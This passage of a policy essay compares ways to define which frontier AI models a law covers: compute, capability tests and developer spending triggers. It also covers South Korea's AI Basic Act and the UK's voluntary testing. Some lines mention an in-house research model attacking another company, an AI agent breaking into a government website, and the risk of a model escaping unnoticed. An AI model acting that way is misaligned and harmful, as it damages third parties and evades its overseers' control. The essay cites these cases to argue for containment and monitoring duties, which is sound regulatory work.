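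Governments can have the same difficulty. In September 2025, South Korea's science ministry thought that no model had reached 10^26 operations, according to Asia Business Daily. Epoch AI had identified Grok 3 as the first to pass that figure seven months earlier. Only xAI had the records needed to settle the disagreement.

A regulator with a right to see those records could fill in most of the unknown cells within days. New York has started registering the developers that its law will cover (김, 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*), so companies there have to work out whether it covers them. Under a voluntary system, the cells could stay unknown indefinitely.

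### Reading the table for errors

The two channel triggers that depend on release have the worst under-inclusion. A rule for public services misses the research model and Mythos 5, which are among the most dangerous models in the table. A rule for published weights misses all three closed models. Only the internal-use trigger is certain to catch the research model.

Some of the misses are correct. A law against catastrophic harm has little reason to cover the companion app, and probably no reason to cover the small distilled model unless it acquired a dangerous capability from its teacher model.

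Whether a trigger is over-inclusive in a given case depends on the duty it imposes. It makes sense for the public-service trigger to cover the companion app if the operator must then protect minors, but not if the operator must pay for a biological weapons evaluation. Likewise, a 60-day wait before publication would burden the start-up that has the distilled model, with almost no gain in safety.

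In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue from cases like the companion app that a model's use matters more than its size. They compare a large pickup truck going 10 mph with small Fiats driven at 90 mph by inexperienced teenagers. They also suggest that a low-compute system in a sensitive field may do more harm than a high-compute model confined to a research lab. That can be true of a system that screens patients or job applicants. But the OpenAI model was supposed to be confined to a lab, and it attacked another company without any customer choosing to use it. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute can trigger closer scrutiny of a model's training data and intended uses.

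Rules based on use can also be very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to jobs or services. It defined a decision so loosely that a company might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post.

### Faults in the trigger and faults in the exemption

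Several entries in the capability column have little to do with how well the test measures hacking. The test misses Kimi K3 only because the rule exempts open models. Without that exemption, it would probably catch K3 but still miss the small distilled model, which would score too low. The test misses the research model because of its timing, and testing that model when it first got access to tools would fix the problem.

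The revenue floor can also weaken a sound trigger. Suppose a well-funded start-up with no customers trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The start-up meets the compute threshold, but the floor exempts it from the strictest duties until its revenue reaches $500 million a year, even though the model's weights may be worth stealing long before then.

A legislature can delete a bad exemption in one line, but fixing a poor proxy takes more work. Compute, for example, is a poor proxy when a model advances the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

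### Looking at the developer's spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity trigger would apply to the start-up if it spent enough. Their sample clause covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The research must involve training models on large and varied data to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above typical human ability. The wording is only illustrative, and a legislature could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine the two.

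OpenAI and Anthropic both spend far more than $1 billion a year. The entity trigger therefore covers Mythos 5, Fable 5 and the research model, even though nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into them. It doesn't cover the companion app or the distilled model if small companies made them. Whether it covers Moonshot would depend on how much the company spends.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons for starting with the company. The group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update the figure less often. A high figure also exempts startups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on a handful of developers.

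Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, paired with a much weaker model that has it. Both could pass under a rule that requires each model to be assessed separately.

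An entity trigger also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their systems and give them new tools, so a duty to report on each new model leads to arguments about which changes are big enough to count. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found, and separately before a decision likely to add a lot of capability.

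Their objection to capability triggers is harder to answer. If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. A spending trigger avoids this problem because it applies whatever the tests find. Treating untested models as covered removes much of the incentive not to test, though a company could still choose not to look beyond the required tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a medicine generally doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The comparison suits hosted models better than open ones, because once Moonshot has published K3, the company's conduct makes little difference to what people do with their copies.

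A company could try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and few companies could plausibly be at the frontier, so a regulator would probably notice. Disputes over which salaries and chips count as AI research seem more likely, and counting only compute spending would reduce them.

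Under-inclusion is a bigger problem, because a spending trigger misses companies well behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in stronger defences for critical infrastructure, and they warn that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty. Kimi K3 caught up with Fable 5 in about six weeks, so this gap in coverage could open while a law is still new.

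They also describe a hybrid in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law. California's SB 53 works largely this way. The hybrid can cover security and staff vetting, but it depends on the compute figures missing from the table.

### Selecting the model, then setting the duty

Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 may be about equally capable, but they reach users through different channels. A model's capability helps a regulator judge how much harm it could do, and its distribution channel determines what anyone can still do to prevent that harm.

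A two-stage law uses compute, capability or the developer's spending to determine which models it covers. The distribution channel then determines the developer's duties, which can change when the developer moves a model from internal use to hosted access or publishes its weights.

The first stage needs a way to reach capable models below the compute threshold, like the European Commission's power to designate such models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites Epoch AI projections of 239 models above 10^26 operations by 2030 and 357 above 10^25. If those projections are right, the lower threshold would cover only about 50% more models, which is a modest added burden if the first consequence of crossing it is a test.

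A short law could combine these elements as follows:

> A developer must test a model for [listed abilities] if it used more than 10^25 operations to train the model, if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, or if the regulator gives reasons to think that the model matches one already covered. A model is covered if it reaches the published level in any listed ability. A model that needs a test is also covered until the regulator accepts the result. The developer of a covered model must contain and monitor it from its first use of software tools, and must assess its risks before staff use it for anything except testing. While outsiders have hosted access, the developer must identify customers and look for misuse across accounts. It must give the regulator 60 days' notice before publishing the weights, and include the results of tests run without safeguards. Whoever offers the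 public a service that simulates a personal relationship must tell users that it is AI and protect minors, whichever model the service uses.

A company that spends $1 billion a year may train thousands of small models, so the regulator should accept a cheap automated test for most of them. The clause does not exempt a model for being open, closed or unreleased.

| Case | Does the clause select it? | Main duty | What could still go wrong |
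|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | Yes, through OpenAI's spending | Contain and monitor it, including during tests | OpenAI might not notice an escape |
| Mythos 5 | Yes, through Anthropic's spending, then the test | Identify partners and monitor their accounts | A thief could use an approved partner's key |
| Fable 5 | Yes, with the same score as Mythos 5 | Identify customers and monitor many more accounts | Resellers could hide who is using it |
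| Kimi K3 | Yes, if its compute or spending is high enough or the regulator demands a test | Give notice before publication | Moonshot could ignore a foreign regulator |
| Small distilled model | No, unless the regulator has evidence about its abilities | None | A dangerous inherited skill could go unnoticed |
| Companion app | No, but the companion rule applies | Tell users it is AI and protect minors | Children could lie about their age |

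The clause resolves the unknowns for OpenAI and Anthropic because it doesn't need their compute figures. It would have applied to the research model by May 2026, when agents were already using tools during training. Kimi K3 is still the weakest case because a regulator outside China may learn how capable such a model is only by testing it after publication, when it is too late for advance notice.

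The same duties apply to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 here, which is simpler than ideal. A longer law could let the developer use weaker safeguards for customers it has vetted, in return for closer monitoring.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act already combines several triggers, though it attaches them to separate duties. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The president had signed the decree containing the detailed thresholds only the day before, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*.

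The law's safety duty applies only to an AI system that meets three conditions, which Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a Korean law firm's guide, sets out:

- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on people's fundamental rights.

The company must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to manage them, and send the results to the science minister.

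Requiring all three conditions exempts harmless large models from the safety duty, but it also exempts a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The third condition depends on a judgement about possible harm, so a company above the compute threshold can still argue that the duty doesn't apply.

The law's revenue and user figures determine which foreign companies need a representative in South Korea. A company with no address or office there must appoint one if it meets any of the following tests, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*:

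| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won (about $662 million) |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) |
| Average daily users in South Korea over the three months before the end of the year | 1 million |

A company that has paid a fine for disobeying a suspension or corrective order may also need a representative. The representative submits the safety results and helps with other duties, so the government has someone it can contact. User numbers are a sensible trigger for this requirement, because a government has reason to want a local contact for a widely used service, even if wide use is little evidence of what the model can do. If a foreign company ran the companion app and half its two million users opened it in South Korea each day, the company would need a representative, but the safety duty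 still wouldn't apply.

Shin & Kim put the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative at 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is 0.003 percent of the revenue threshold in the first test, so a large company would lose little by ignoring the rule. The government is also delaying most investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious events such as deaths. It is too early to judge how the law works in practice.

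Internal use is a weak point in South Korea's law too, because the law applies to companies that "provide" AI. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reports a warning from the lawyer Kang Ji-won about a bank that screens loan applicants with its own model. The bank could argue that it provides only loans to customers and uses the AI internally, and so might not have to tell applicants about it. Kang wants the government to rule out that reading, but doesn't claim that it is correct. The European Commission's guidelines already rule out a similar argument where a model affects people's rights.

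### The UK's voluntary testing

The United Kingdom has no law for frontier AI, so developers face no legal threshold. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. In October 2026, the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with leading developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

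This arrangement has some advantages over a fixed trigger. The institute can choose whichever models look dangerous without first establishing how much compute they used. Once Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, the institute can also test that model without asking Moonshot, because anyone can download them. To test OpenAI's research model, it would have had to know that the model existed and get OpenAI's consent.

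In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considered this inadequate. It points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt deployment, weak controls on internal use, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. It recommends a package of measures, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

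Ministers have given mixed signals. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary", and the government said it would consider ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that in December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI.

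Reynolds has a point about development, since most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies. But a British law could set conditions for companies that sell hosted access in Britain, as South Korea does for foreign providers. Australia plans to impose safety duties on frontier companies that want to do business there, according to 김, though it hasn't yet chosen its trigger. The plan came after OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website.

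### Who updates the thresholds, and how often

South Korea put its compute figure in a presidential decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly. The European Commission has a similar power over its threshold, while California needs a new law to change its figure.

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with the private sector. Sexton would also give the power to the federal government, because companies offer the same models across state borders. A single definition would prevent two states from counting the same training run differently. Because the companies CAISI consulted would have an interest in the result, CAISI should publish their advice and its own reasons.

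Each part of the sample clause needs its own review schedule. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a compute threshold left unchanged for two years ends up 36 times too high. The regulator should review the threshold at least once a year and have the power to change it sooner. It could probably review the spending figure every two or three years. It should review the capability tests whenever attackers get much better tools or defenders close the weaknesses that a test relies on.

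Legislators can limit this power without slowing the regulator down much. They could let the regulator change the numbers but reserve changes to the list of abilities and duties for themselves. They could also let an urgent change take effect at once and lapse after six months unless the legislature approves it.

### When the developer, host and app are different companies

Suppose a start-up in Seoul builds a companion app on Kimi K3 and rents access to the model from a local cloud company. Moonshot trained the model, the cloud company runs it, and the start-up deals with the users.

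South Korean law distinguishes between a company that develops and provides AI and one that uses another company's AI to offer a product or service. One company can be both. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that developing AI includes modifying an existing model in some ways, so the start-up could become a developer if it changed K3 enough. According to 김, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, argues that the law still doesn't adequately divide responsibility between developers and operators.

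The most workable division follows what each company knows and controls:

| Company | What only it can do well | Suitable duties |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, the developer | Test the model before anyone else has it | Dangerous-ability tests, notice before publication |
| The cloud company, as host | See requests from many customers and cut them off | Identifying customers, detecting misuse, suspending accounts |
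| The start-up, as app operator | Decide how the companion behaves and who can use it | Telling users it is AI, protecting minors, handling complaints |

A law should also require the developer to tell the host and the start-up its test results and the model's known weaknesses. It should prevent the developer from using a contract to shift its testing duty to a customer that couldn't perform it.

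If Moonshot refuses to cooperate, the cloud company can still test K3's abilities, because it has the weights. Making the host responsible for those tests would give the regulator a local company to deal with, though some hosts would drop the model to avoid the expense. Losing some hosts is tolerable for the few models that reach the capability threshold, but requiring similar tests for every open model would drive hosts away from thousands of harmless ones.

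Responsibility is harder to assign when a model changes after delivery. Jeong raises the case of a model that worked when its developer supplied it but became faulty after later training or an update. The company that made the change is best placed to test the new version and should tell the others before they start using it. All three would also need to keep records of what the model did, because an AI agent can take many steps in a few seconds, and without them investigators may be unable to find the step that went wrong.
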